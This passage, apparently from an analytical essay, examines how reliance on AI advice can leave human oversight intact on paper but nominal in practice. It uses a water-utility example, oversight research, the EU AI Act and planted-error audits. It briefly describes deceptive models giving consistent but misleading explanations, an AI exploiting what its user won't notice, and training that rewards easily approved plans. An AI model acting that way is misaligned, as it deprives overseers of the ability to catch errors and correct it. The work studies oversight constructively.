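- the same explanation with equally long but unhelpful material, to check whether any benefit comes merely from reading for longer.

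Within each group, half the participants would make their own decision before seeing the recommendation, and the other half would only approve or reject it. The participants should include both experienced operators and newcomers, since losing the ability and never learning it may have different causes.

At the end, the researchers would give participants an ordinary pump decision. The upstream data, which participants could open if they wished, would show a solvent leak, but nobody would mention the river. The main result would be how many people asked about the river. If 30% of people with decision-sufficient explanations asked, compared with 45% of people who had read about the wider system, the experiment would need about 160 people for each type of explanation, or 490 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing operators with newcomers would require more people.

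If the wider explanations helped even people who only approved or rejected recommendations, the utility could protect its managers' understanding by adding a few sentences to each report. If only practice helped, those sentences would waste attention, and managers would do better to make some of the decisions themselves.

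## Other sources of new questions

Managers who can no longer raise new questions may still get them from other sources, mainly other people, the AI itself, and explanations that deliberately cover more than the decision requires. The argument's third premise is that no other source reliably supplies what a decision-sufficient explanation omits.

### Relying on what other people know

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that it is often rational to believe something without having the evidence for it. If a patient has good reason to think that a doctor has good reasons for a diagnosis, the patient has good reason to accept it, even if they can't follow the evidence. Almassi (2007) explains in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* that Hardwig thought no one could collect the evidence for everything they believe, because the world is too vast and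 a person's time and intellect are too limited.

Experts depend on one another too. Hardwig gave the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, some of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at particular numbers in it. He concluded that either people can know things without having the evidence, or the group knows something that no member knows alone.

On this view, broad understanding only has to exist somewhere in the community. The manager of the water utility doesn't need to know how solvents behave in rivers if a chemist does. In *Authority*, Willard (1990) also holds that public decision-makers cannot avoid relying on experts and that demanding individuals master complex fields is unsatisfactory. But Willard warns that deference to authority tends to close off debate.

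Hardwig's argument works better for answers than for questions. A manager who wonders about solvents can call a chemist, but a manager who has never thought of contamination has no reason to. The chemist would have to make the call instead, and would first need to hear about the leak, realise that the town draws its water downstream, and know whom to tell.

### When everyone reads the same report

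A community also loses much of its advantage if all its members get their information from the same source. Suppose 20 people at the utility could raise the alarm. Any report they read has a 25% chance of mentioning the upstream reading, and only people who see the reading can ask about the river, each with a 20% chance of doing so. Each person has a 5% chance of asking overall, but the chance that at least one of them asks depends on how many different relevance filters the group relies on.

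| Filters among the 20 people | Chance that at least one person asks |
|---|---|
| One for everybody | 25% |
| Two, each serving ten people | 40% |
| Four, each serving five people | 52% |
| A separate one for each person | 64% |

Hiring more people hardly helps if they all read the same report. With 100 people, the chance is still 25% if they share one filter, but over 99% if each has a separate one. The utility could easily overlook the problem, because each employee is equally well informed in every row of the table.

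These figures assume that the filters make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if they are all AI systems with similar training. A better second source might be someone who doesn't use the AI, such as an angler who sees dead fish below the factory. The utility can't count on anglers, since the solvent might harm people without killing fish, but it can at least publish a telephone number that reaches someone with the power to close the intake. It will also need specialists who keep learning, and they may stop if AI advice gives them less reason to learn, as in the knowledge-collapse model.

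### Advisers who are supposed to disagree

*The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), by the political scientist Alexander George, proposes a system in which advisers from different parts of the government argue for different policies in front of the president. The president must also manage the debate by making sure that the advocates cover the range of interesting options, compensating for differences in their resources, and correcting faults in the process before they affect the decision. A neutral official, or custodian, can do much of this work, as long as the custodian isn't also arguing for a policy.

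George identified nine ways in which advice can go wrong. They include cases where:

- the president and the advisers agree too readily on what the problem is;
- the advisers settle their differences in private and then present a unanimous recommendation;
- nobody argues for an unpopular option;
- the president depends on a single channel of information;
- only a plan's supporters have examined its main assumptions;
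- the advisers agree among themselves that the president must face a difficult decision, but none of them is willing to raise it.

The 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion shows why the assumptions matter. The CIA officers who planned the landing in Cuba also judged its chances of success, without formally consulting the agency's intelligence analysts.

The manager who relies on one AI has one source of information and never sees advisers disagree. To use George's system, the utility could require an operations engineer, a finance officer and a public health officer to comment on every large purchase. The health officer would need direct access to the monitoring stations. If all three prepared by asking the same AI about the pump, they could disagree strongly and still all be unaware of the leak.

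Even with separate data, a meeting about the pump may cover only the pump. George wanted advocates to cover the options on a given issue, and contamination is a different issue, so the system has the same limitation as a debate between two AI advisers. The last fault on the list is the closest to an unposed decision, but in that case the advisers already know that a decision is needed. A simple remedy would be to let the health officer add any item to the agenda, even one unrelated to the purchase.

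The evidence for organised disagreement is moderately encouraging. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, a review of three decades of research, found that devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the favoured option, helps somewhat to promote diverse views but has serious practical difficulties. Multiple advocacy takes several people's time, so a utility would probably use it when planning a new reservoir but not for routine pump replacements.

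### Questions that come from the AI

The AI might be a better source of questions than any of these people. It already has the upstream reading, and it would probably have mentioned the leak if it had been given the broader instruction suggested earlier, to report anything relevant to safe water.

However, an AI with such an instruction could easily produce hundreds of questions a day, more than the manager can read, so somebody has to choose which ones the manager sees. If the AI chooses, it is again filtering for relevance, but now it has to judge which questions are important rather than which facts bear on a stated decision.

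Researchers have begun to measure this kind of judgement. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had an AI write proposals for AI safety research, which experienced researchers scored from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set of proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers were strongly confident. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

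The test is too small to show that even the best model has any skill. A model that guessed would score 60% or more about 4% of the time, and Baig and colleagues tested many models. Almost all of them scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The models may have had too little chance to think. A commenter on *TASTE*'s post on the forum LessWrong objected that Fable 5 had used very little text to reason and could not search the web, and estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Baig and colleagues also found some evidence that models comparing two proposals for the same question gave too much weight to how well each one answered it. Fable 5 did better when the proposals came from different questions, scoring 69% on 74 pairs. An AI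 adviser with the same tendency might prefer questions about the pump to questions about the river.

The researchers' disagreements are just as important. Before they discussed the proposals, their estimated agreement was 53%, barely better than chance. The benchmark leaves out most of the cases they disagreed about, so it can't show whether an AI would choose well in those cases or whether they have a right answer.

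### Good at methods, less good at questions

AI systems do much better when someone else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts fixed problems in AI research and measured how much computing they needed to make progress. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used its experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about one-thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. Sherburn counts picking interesting problems as part of research taste, but the benchmark doesn't measure that part.

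*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) found that AI agents didn't need human help to come up with methods. The agents tried to reduce ten known faults in AI models, such as deception, and their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. Starting the agents off with human ideas didn't improve their results. But people had already decided that these faults were worth fixing and had built tests for them.

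The clearest comparison between methods and questions comes from *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026), in which Hall and Myers asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. They showed the models summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist, as examples of good work. Doctoral students and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing which were which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly, and which question would teach more about something important.

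GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but designs from almost all the models released since January 2026 beat Snyder's more than half the time. The graders still found many of the newer models' questions substantially less valuable than Snyder's. This was a hard test because Snyder's papers were highly cited work from a long career, while nobody had selected the models' proposals for quality.

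The human graders also did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that people may value a research question partly because a person came up with it, in which case no AI could win by producing better ones. A simpler explanation is that importance is hard to judge in advance. *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt at a benchmark, avoided human judges by asking models to predict how quickly papers would gather citations. The models did badly, but its developers suspected that citations were a flawed measure of a good project.

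Small differences in an AI's judgement matter a lot when it has many questions to rank. Suppose it produces 200 questions, only one of them important, and the manager reads the top ten. The figures in the table hold if the AI's scores for important and unimportant questions follow bell curves of the same width.

| How often the AI prefers the important question in a pair | Chance that the manager sees it |
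|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 60% | 10% |
| 77% | 27% |
| 90% | 56% |

The manager would miss the important question nine times in ten if the AI performed as well as the best model on TASTE. Even an AI that agreed with experts as often as experts agree with one another would usually fail to show the manager that question.

But this is too pessimistic about the solvent, because almost everyone agrees that poison in drinking water is important, and an AI that knew about it would surely rank it near the top. The research benchmarks concern questions whose value even experts dispute. So AI is likely to be a good source of questions about familiar dangers, but a much less certain one when people don't yet agree on what matters.

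### Teaching people concepts they had not asked about

The AI could also teach people enough to think of more questions themselves. The best evidence that this is possible comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, studied AlphaZero, an AI that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for concepts, meaning patterns behind its plans. They kept those that contained something missing from human games and helped another AI choose better moves.

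Four of the world's best grandmasters then took part in an experiment. They first tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated three or four of the concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same positions, and finally they tried new positions based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
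|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, to provoke a pawn advance that would weaken the opponent's king, and then brought it back to the same square. The weakness made it possible to sacrifice the queen later. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan in none of the four positions for that concept before the lesson, and in two of four afterwards.

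The experiment was small, with each player facing only 12 to 16 positions in each test. Together, the players answered 13 out of 52 correctly before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's help, and the second set of positions may have been easier. Not every lesson worked. One player found AlphaZero's move for a concept before the lesson but missed the move in a new position afterwards.

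The scores may understate how much the players learned to notice, though. Schut and colleagues report that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final positions but then chose another. The test counted these answers as wrong even though the players had thought of the move. The researchers suspect that human players overlook some plans because they follow general principles, such as getting the king to safety early. If so, the lessons helped the players consider plans they would otherwise have missed, a problem close to unawareness.

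A chess player, however, always knows there is a move to find, while nobody tells the manager to look for a plan involving the river. The grandmasters were also exceptionally able and motivated students. Their results show that an AI can teach a concept that people had never asked about, but not that a busy manager would learn one from a paragraph at the end of a pump report.

### An AI that keeps track of what its user understands

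Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose making the AI more like a tutor. In *agentic interpretability*, an AI talks with a person at length and builds a model of what that person knows, so that it can help them understand the AI. It may offer explanations the person hasn't requested or suggest subjects to explore. Kim and colleagues value understanding the AI for its own sake and for the decisions it improves.

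This could deal directly with the manager's problem. If the AI had noticed over months of conversation that the manager never mentioned water quality, it could explain why factories upstream matter. A manager who used to be a chemist might need only one sentence, while a former accountant might need an example. Kim and colleagues imagine something similar for AI developers, who could talk to a model trained on their project's whole history and learn about patterns they had overlooked.

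The approach depends on a cooperative AI. Anything that shows the AI what a person doesn't know could also show it which omissions that person won't notice. Kim and colleagues accept that a conversation may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model, and think that studying a model's internal workings directly may suit high-stakes uses better. They suggest combining the two by altering a model's internal activity while asking it to explain what has changed, which would make it harder for a deceptive model to give consistent explanations. Even an honest model may explain its behaviour poorly, because models often lack information about what causes it.

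It would also be hard to tell whether the tutoring works, since each person's answers change the rest of the conversation. Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether people can predict what the AI will do in new cases or perform better on a later task. Neither test would measure whether people raise more new questions, and the proposal has no experimental results of its own.

### Who would read a longer explanation?

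Broader explanations raise Herbert Simon's problem of attention again. Suppose the manager makes 40 decisions a week and the AI adds three minutes of background to each explanation. Reading it would take the manager 104 hours a year, which would cost $10,400 at $100 an hour. In the earlier example with a 10% risk of contamination and a cheap test, thinking of the intake question saved $47,000. If such a question came up once a year, the background would have to raise the manager's chance of thinking of it by about 22 percentage points to cover its cost.

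Spending one hour a month on how the river, the factories and the treatment works affect one another would take only 12 hours a year, and would need to raise the chance by less than 3 points. Broad understanding carries over from one decision to the next, so the AI can keep its explanations of individual decisions short if people regularly learn about the wider system at other times.

Making those lessons optional probably wouldn't work. In an experiment by Alex Chan, people often declined explanations. Declining can be a sensible way to save time, but it can also be a way to avoid unwelcome information. Managers who are unaware of contamination see no use for lessons about the river, so the people who would benefit most may be the least likely to accept them.

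The utility could require its managers to attend, but they might still not pay attention. The chess experiment suggests a better format than extra reading, since the grandmasters had to try each position before they saw AlphaZero's answer. Once a month, the manager could look at a page of readings from the river and the treatment works, decide what to investigate, and only then see what the AI would have investigated.

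### When the third premise holds

Premise 3 is too strong. At the water utility, an AI with broader instructions would probably have mentioned the leak. A health officer with separate data and control over part of the agenda might also have raised it, and regular lessons about the river would have made the manager more likely to ask.

However, these sources can all fail together. If the AI never received the upstream reading, it can't ask about the leak, and its briefing for the health officer and its lessons for the manager will omit the leak too. The premise therefore holds when every source depends on the same filter, but fails when at least one well-informed source doesn't and can raise a question with the manager without being asked.

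Even this may not be enough in research and other work where people dispute what is important. The manager would recognise the danger as soon as someone mentioned solvent in the drinking water. But a scientist who hears an unfamiliar question may not be able to tell whether it is worth years of work, and other experts may disagree about it.

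## Oversight that is intact on paper only

Last year, the manager of the water utility approved 196 of the AI's 200 recommendations. The manager may have studied all of them and stopped the four that looked wrong, or may have refused four at random to seem diligent. The approval rate is 98% in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether the manager would have stopped a bad recommendation.

This suggests that oversight is nominal if the overseer would have acted the same way whether the proposal was good or bad. This test is relevant to the argument's last two steps, that oversight needs people who can raise new questions and that oversight can become nominal while its powers stay intact.

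### What an approval rate hides

If 1% of the AI's recommendations are bad, a careful manager who stops 80% of the bad ones and 1% of the good ones will approve 98.2% overall. A manager who refuses 2% at random will approve 98%. Subtracting the percentage of good recommendations a manager stops from the percentage of bad ones gives a better measure than the approval rate. The result is 79 percentage points for the careful manager and zero for the one who refuses at random.

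Justified trust can also look like nominal oversight. If the AI has given good advice about pumps for years, a sensible manager will approve most purchases at a glance and save time for the unusual ones. This is real oversight as long as the manager would still notice a bad recommendation.

The loss of oversight is easier to recognise when a law removes it. If the town council took away the manager's right to refuse, opponents could read the new rule and campaign against it, but they have no such rule to oppose when the manager keeps the right and no longer knows when to use it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns of an illusion of human control when organisations make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. The manager in this case has the means but doesn't know when to use them.

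The test also depends on what could have gone wrong. In the original story, the pump recommendation was good, and the manager would have refused a bad one but did nothing about the solvent. So we also need to check whether the manager would have acted differently if something outside the proposal had required it. A manager can have real oversight of pump purchases but only nominal oversight of the river's safety.

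### The right to decide and control over decisions

Control can pass to an adviser without any change in the rules. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over some of a company's decisions, but its top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the company's divisions propose.

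In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out how good several possible projects are. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and then picks the project she prefers. If she fails, she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because she might choose something worse by herself. The subordinate is informed, and so has a proposal to make, with probability *e*. The subordinate therefore decides with probability

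(1 − *E*)*e*

If the manager is the superior and the AI is a subordinate with *e* = 0.95, the result depends on how often the manager is independently informed.

| | Manager informed 60% of the time | Manager informed 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Manager decides | 60% | 10% |
| AI decides | 38% | 85.5% |
| Neither is informed | 2% | 4.5% |

The manager has exactly the same veto in both columns.

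The utility loses more from this shift when the AI's aims are further from the manager's. Suppose the best project is worth 100 to the utility and the AI's choice is worth 90 on average. When *E* falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the average result falls from about 94 to 87. If the AI's choice is worth only 50, the same drop in *E* lowers the average result from 79 to about 53.

In the model, a sensible manager might also let *E* fall, because there is less reason to study anything independently as the AI improves. An informed manager gets 100. An uninformed manager who relies on an AI with *e* = 0.5 gets 45 on average, so being informed is worth 55. When *e* rises to 0.95, the uninformed manager gets 85.5, and being informed is worth only 14.5. The manager could therefore move from the first column of the table to the second through a series of reasonable decisions.

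Aghion and Tirole show that a superior may gain by interfering less, or even by handing over the right to decide, because subordinates put more effort into finding good projects when they are less likely to be overruled. In their model, it is always best for a firm to give superiors more people to supervise than they can comfortably manage, because this convinces subordinates that their initiative will pay off. This reason for delegating is weaker with an AI, which will presumably analyse pump data just as thoroughly after the manager has refused its last three recommendations, but delegating still saves the manager's attention.

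They also distinguish rubber-stamping from deliberate restraint. A superior who knows enough to overrule a subordinate may let minor decisions stand and step in only when the stakes are high. She keeps her real authority, although an observer might see her refuse nothing for months.

An uninformed superior can still have some power. In the main model she accepts every proposal because none would leave her worse off than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that if one project would do harm, she can withhold approval until the subordinate proves he isn't proposing that one. The manager could likewise refuse every pump until the AI supplied measurements of wear. But the superior in the model has a complete list of projects and lacks only their values, so this power doesn't help with a decision that was never posed.

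Aghion and Tirole's approach follows the sociologist Max Weber's work on government. In *Economy and Society* (1922), Weber compared a politician facing trained officials to a dilettante facing experts. The politician can give the officials orders, but they know the files and the procedures, and Weber thought they protected this advantage by keeping what they knew secret. As a remedy, he proposed in a 1918 essay that parliament investigate the administration and have experts cross-examined under oath, but this would mainly help a politician who already suspected something.

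### Which condition fails

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | The manager in the original story |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A way to make a real difference to the system or its effects | Can close the intake |
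| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to see the risk and know what would reduce it | Has not thought of contamination |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | Is alert and free to act |
| Fitting intentions | The will to reduce risks, as the role requires | Wants the town's water to be safe |

An overseer whose stop button doesn't work lacks causal power and has only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. In Weber's example, Frederick the Great also lacked causal power, because his officials ignored his decrees against serfdom. An overseer who can no longer raise new questions loses epistemic access, but this can leave the other three conditions, including causal power, unaffected.

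Sterz and colleagues hold that overseers know enough when they can achieve their relevant objectives, and the manager's objective is safe and affordable water. The report contained everything the pump decision required, so it gave the manager full epistemic access to that decision. But a decision-sufficient explanation may give very little epistemic access to the job as a whole.

Their own list of aids to oversight has this problem. It includes tools that select which of a system's outputs a person should review, such as one that sets aside job applicants whom an AI has obviously assessed fairly. The reviewer can then study the remaining cases more carefully. But the tool is a relevance filter, and if it wrongly sets aside an unfair assessment, the reviewer is less likely to find it than without the tool.

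In their account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible, so the manager is not responsible for the town's drinking the solvent, despite having had the power to prevent it. One could still blame the manager for becoming so ignorant, or blame whoever designed the reports. *Don't blame me* (2026) ran an experiment on how people experience this kind of situation. Overseers who had no meaningful choice before a drone crashed felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. The experiment measured what people felt they knew, which can differ from what they knew, but it suggests that an overseer who only ever receives one obvious option may come to feel like a bystander.

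Poor understanding can also weaken an overseer's motivation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to use what they understood of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to look for marks it had wrongly awarded. An overseer without that understanding is mostly left with checking everything, the approach that frustrated participants.

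### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act is probably the best-known law that demands human oversight of AI. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the version that the European Parliament approved in 2024, which Sterz and colleagues analyse, overseers must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

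- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Sterz and colleagues match the last two items to causal power and self-control, and the first and third to epistemic access. The warning about over-reliance concerns both epistemic access and self-control. The article contains little about intentions, although the Act's penalties give companies a reason to comply. Sterz and colleagues also note that the article omits the system's input, which an overseer may need to understand as much as the output.

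The water example suggests a wider gap, because all five items concern the AI system and its output, and none requires the overseer to understand the river. The manager could know the AI's limitations, interpret the pump report correctly and have a working stop button, and still never think of contamination. A court might close this gap by relying on the article's general aim, since an overseer who can't recognise a danger to health is unlikely to prevent it. But an inspector checking only the five items would probably find nothing wrong. The article might not even cover the pump adviser, because the Act treats AI in water supply as high-risk when it is a safety component, and software that recommends purchases may not be one.

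Article 14 does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The trade federation Leaseurope gives 2 August 2028 as the date for systems embedded in products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* identifies the postponed part of the Act as sections 1 to 3 of the third chapter, which include Article 14. Companies therefore still have about a year to choose their overseers and decide what those people will need to know.

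### How people oversee AI in practice

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that tested whether explanations help people judge an AI's recommendations. The 228 evaluators screened 48 innovations, making 3,002 decisions. Some had no AI, some saw only its recommendations, and others also saw a written rationale for each one.

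Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to make the decision it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Both groups with AI also made better decisions than the group without it, so following the AI was often wise. However, the written rationales increased compliance without further improving decisions. If the rationales had helped people tell good recommendations from bad ones, decisions should have improved further. People seem to have responded instead to how persuasive a rationale was and how consistent it was across the criteria.

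Lane and colleagues also found tentative evidence that the rationales led people to reject more of the unconventional ideas with high potential. This kind of mistake would concern an overseer most, because rejected projects are rarely carried out, so evaluators would have trouble learning that they were wrong.

Software developers now oversee AI agents every day, and Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced ones about how they do it. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they reviewed the results, many relied on shortcuts:

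- they read the agent's plan and assumed it had followed the plan;
- they took passing tests as proof that the code was correct;
- they skimmed the code or the agent's summary of its changes;
- they trusted the agent when the subject was unfamiliar.

One developer released a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another developer gave two agents the same task and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement is weak reassurance if both agents tend to miss the same problems.

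Each shortcut saves a lot of time but works best for problems that someone has already considered. A test can reveal a fault only if its author thought to test for it. The developers in the study still had full power to reject the code, and some used it strictly. One read and approved every line because colleagues would later ask exactly how the code worked.

The interviews also contain evidence against the worry. Many developers had shifted their effort to an earlier stage, drafting plans with the agent and challenging its choices. One described asking it why the code needed two classes and why it had arranged the folders in a certain way. People may review finished work less because they have already asked their best questions. But they need to know enough to challenge a plan, and one developer found it hard to make even small changes to code that an agent had written.

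Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and agents have since taken on much longer tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe how the developers oversaw their agents, but they didn't measure how many faults the developers' shortcuts missed.

Mitchell and colleagues think the problem gets worse with time, and sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend an argument the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983 about industrial automation. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice, but they still have to handle the hardest cases, where the machine fails.

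Mitchell and colleagues add a mechanism that was absent from the machines Bainbridge wrote about. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions, including their approvals. A tired overseer approves confident, easily skimmed plans without checking them. If developers count these approvals as successes, training will produce more such plans, and overseers will have even less reason to stop and think. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and do not demonstrate it experimentally. Other evidence makes its first half, in which overseers approve plans without checking them, plausible, since the physicians who gave up sound judgements about heart recordings did so within 40 cases.

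Some people expect overseers to adapt, just as people learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people a document to evaluate, whereas with an agent, they are asked to authorise a series of actions while it is still working. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are improving. Settling the question would require following the same overseers for several years, which neither side has done.

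Even people whose whole job is to judge an AI's answers may use AI to do it, so that a human has checked the answers only on paper. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026), an opinion article, cites a report that several contractors who graded ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

### Oversight that needs no new questions

Some overseers can do their jobs well without curiosity. An operator told to close the intake whenever the solvent level passes a fixed limit doesn't need to know where solvents come from or what they do to people. This oversight passes the counterfactual test because the operator would have closed the intake if the level had been too high. Gaube and colleagues count comparing a system's behaviour with preset thresholds as a normal part of monitoring.

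Fixed limits have advantages over judgement. They work just as well at night, and an AI's persuasive explanation can't change them. When a known danger can be measured reliably, the utility would be foolish to depend on a manager to ask the right question.

But someone has to decide what to measure, set the limit, and notice when conditions change. If a new factory uses a chemical that the daily test doesn't detect, the operator will follow the instructions correctly and leave the intake open. In the 737 MAX case, after the software's designers changed the limits on when it could operate, people continued to rely on an earlier assurance about those limits.

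The operator doesn't have to be the one who notices. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as several layers: some people correct individual outputs, others watch how the system performs over weeks, and others enforce the rules. A utility could have ten operators who follow fixed limits and one scientist who asks whether the limits still make sense. It would then need to protect the scientist's understanding and make sure the operators' observations reached the scientist. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the expertise needed for oversight comes from professionals' dealings with one another, and that AI advice that seems certain gives them less reason to consult their colleagues. The article is an opinion piece, but a layered system does seem vulnerable to this, because its layers work only if people talk to each other.

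So premise 4 is false for many individual overseers. It is much more plausible for the arrangement as a whole, where at least one person with access to those in charge must be able to raise a question that no limit covers. The conclusion needs a similar restriction, because a utility with working limits has real oversight of every danger they cover and only nominal oversight of the rest. If the limits cover nearly all of the serious dangers, the remaining danger may be small enough to accept, though nobody can calculate its size exactly.

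### How to find out

Because the approval rate reveals so little, a utility would need other evidence to know whether its oversight was nominal. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how long people take over each review. If recommendations become more complicated but reviews take no longer, the overseer's attention may be slipping. They also suggest tracking how often people disagree with the AI, although that rate will fall if the AI improves. Aghion and Tirole point out a further complication: subordinates don't bother to propose what they expect their superior to refuse. An AI that had learned a strict manager's standards would rarely be overruled, even though the manager's oversight had shaped everything it proposed.

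Planted errors are a more direct test, because they show what an overseer does when a proposal is bad. Airports similarly insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The utility could add 20 faulty pump recommendations to a year's work and cancel any that the manager approved. If the manager caught none, the utility could be 95% confident that the true detection rate was below 14%. If the manager caught 16, the rate would probably be between 56% and 94%.

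However, planted errors in pump reports test only whether the manager understands pumps. To test whether the manager can raise new questions, the utility would also have to plant problems outside the reports. It could, for example, put a false solvent reading in the upstream data, which the manager can open at any time, and send an ordinary pump recommendation on the same day. Three managers with the same approval rate might perform very differently on this test.

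| Manager | Real recommendations approved | Faulty pump reports caught | River problems raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the whole system | 98% | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Understands only pumps | 98% | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Approves out of habit | 98% | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The first two managers would get the same score on a test that used only planted errors. The river test needs more care because someone has to reveal the truth before the manager spends $20,000 on closing the intake. Like any planted problem, it also covers only what the staff have already thought of.

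The questions that overseers ask without prompting might help with this. Mitchell and colleagues propose recording whether people ask for more information when the stakes rise, because a reviewer who has stopped asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. The idea is new and they have not tested it. Counting all questions would be a mistake, since the students who asked their tutors the most questions did not get the best marks. The utility could instead count questions about matters the AI's report didn't mention, and have someone with separate information judge whether each was worth asking.

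Measurements like these can do harm if managers' pay or promotion depends on them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working for the score. For example, a manager required to ask five original questions a month would come up with five just to meet the quota. It would be safer to use the results to decide when a manager needs training or a period of working without the AI. The utility should also give credit for sensible questions with dull answers. Asking whether the river is clean is better evidence of real oversight than a year of approvals, even if the answer is yes.
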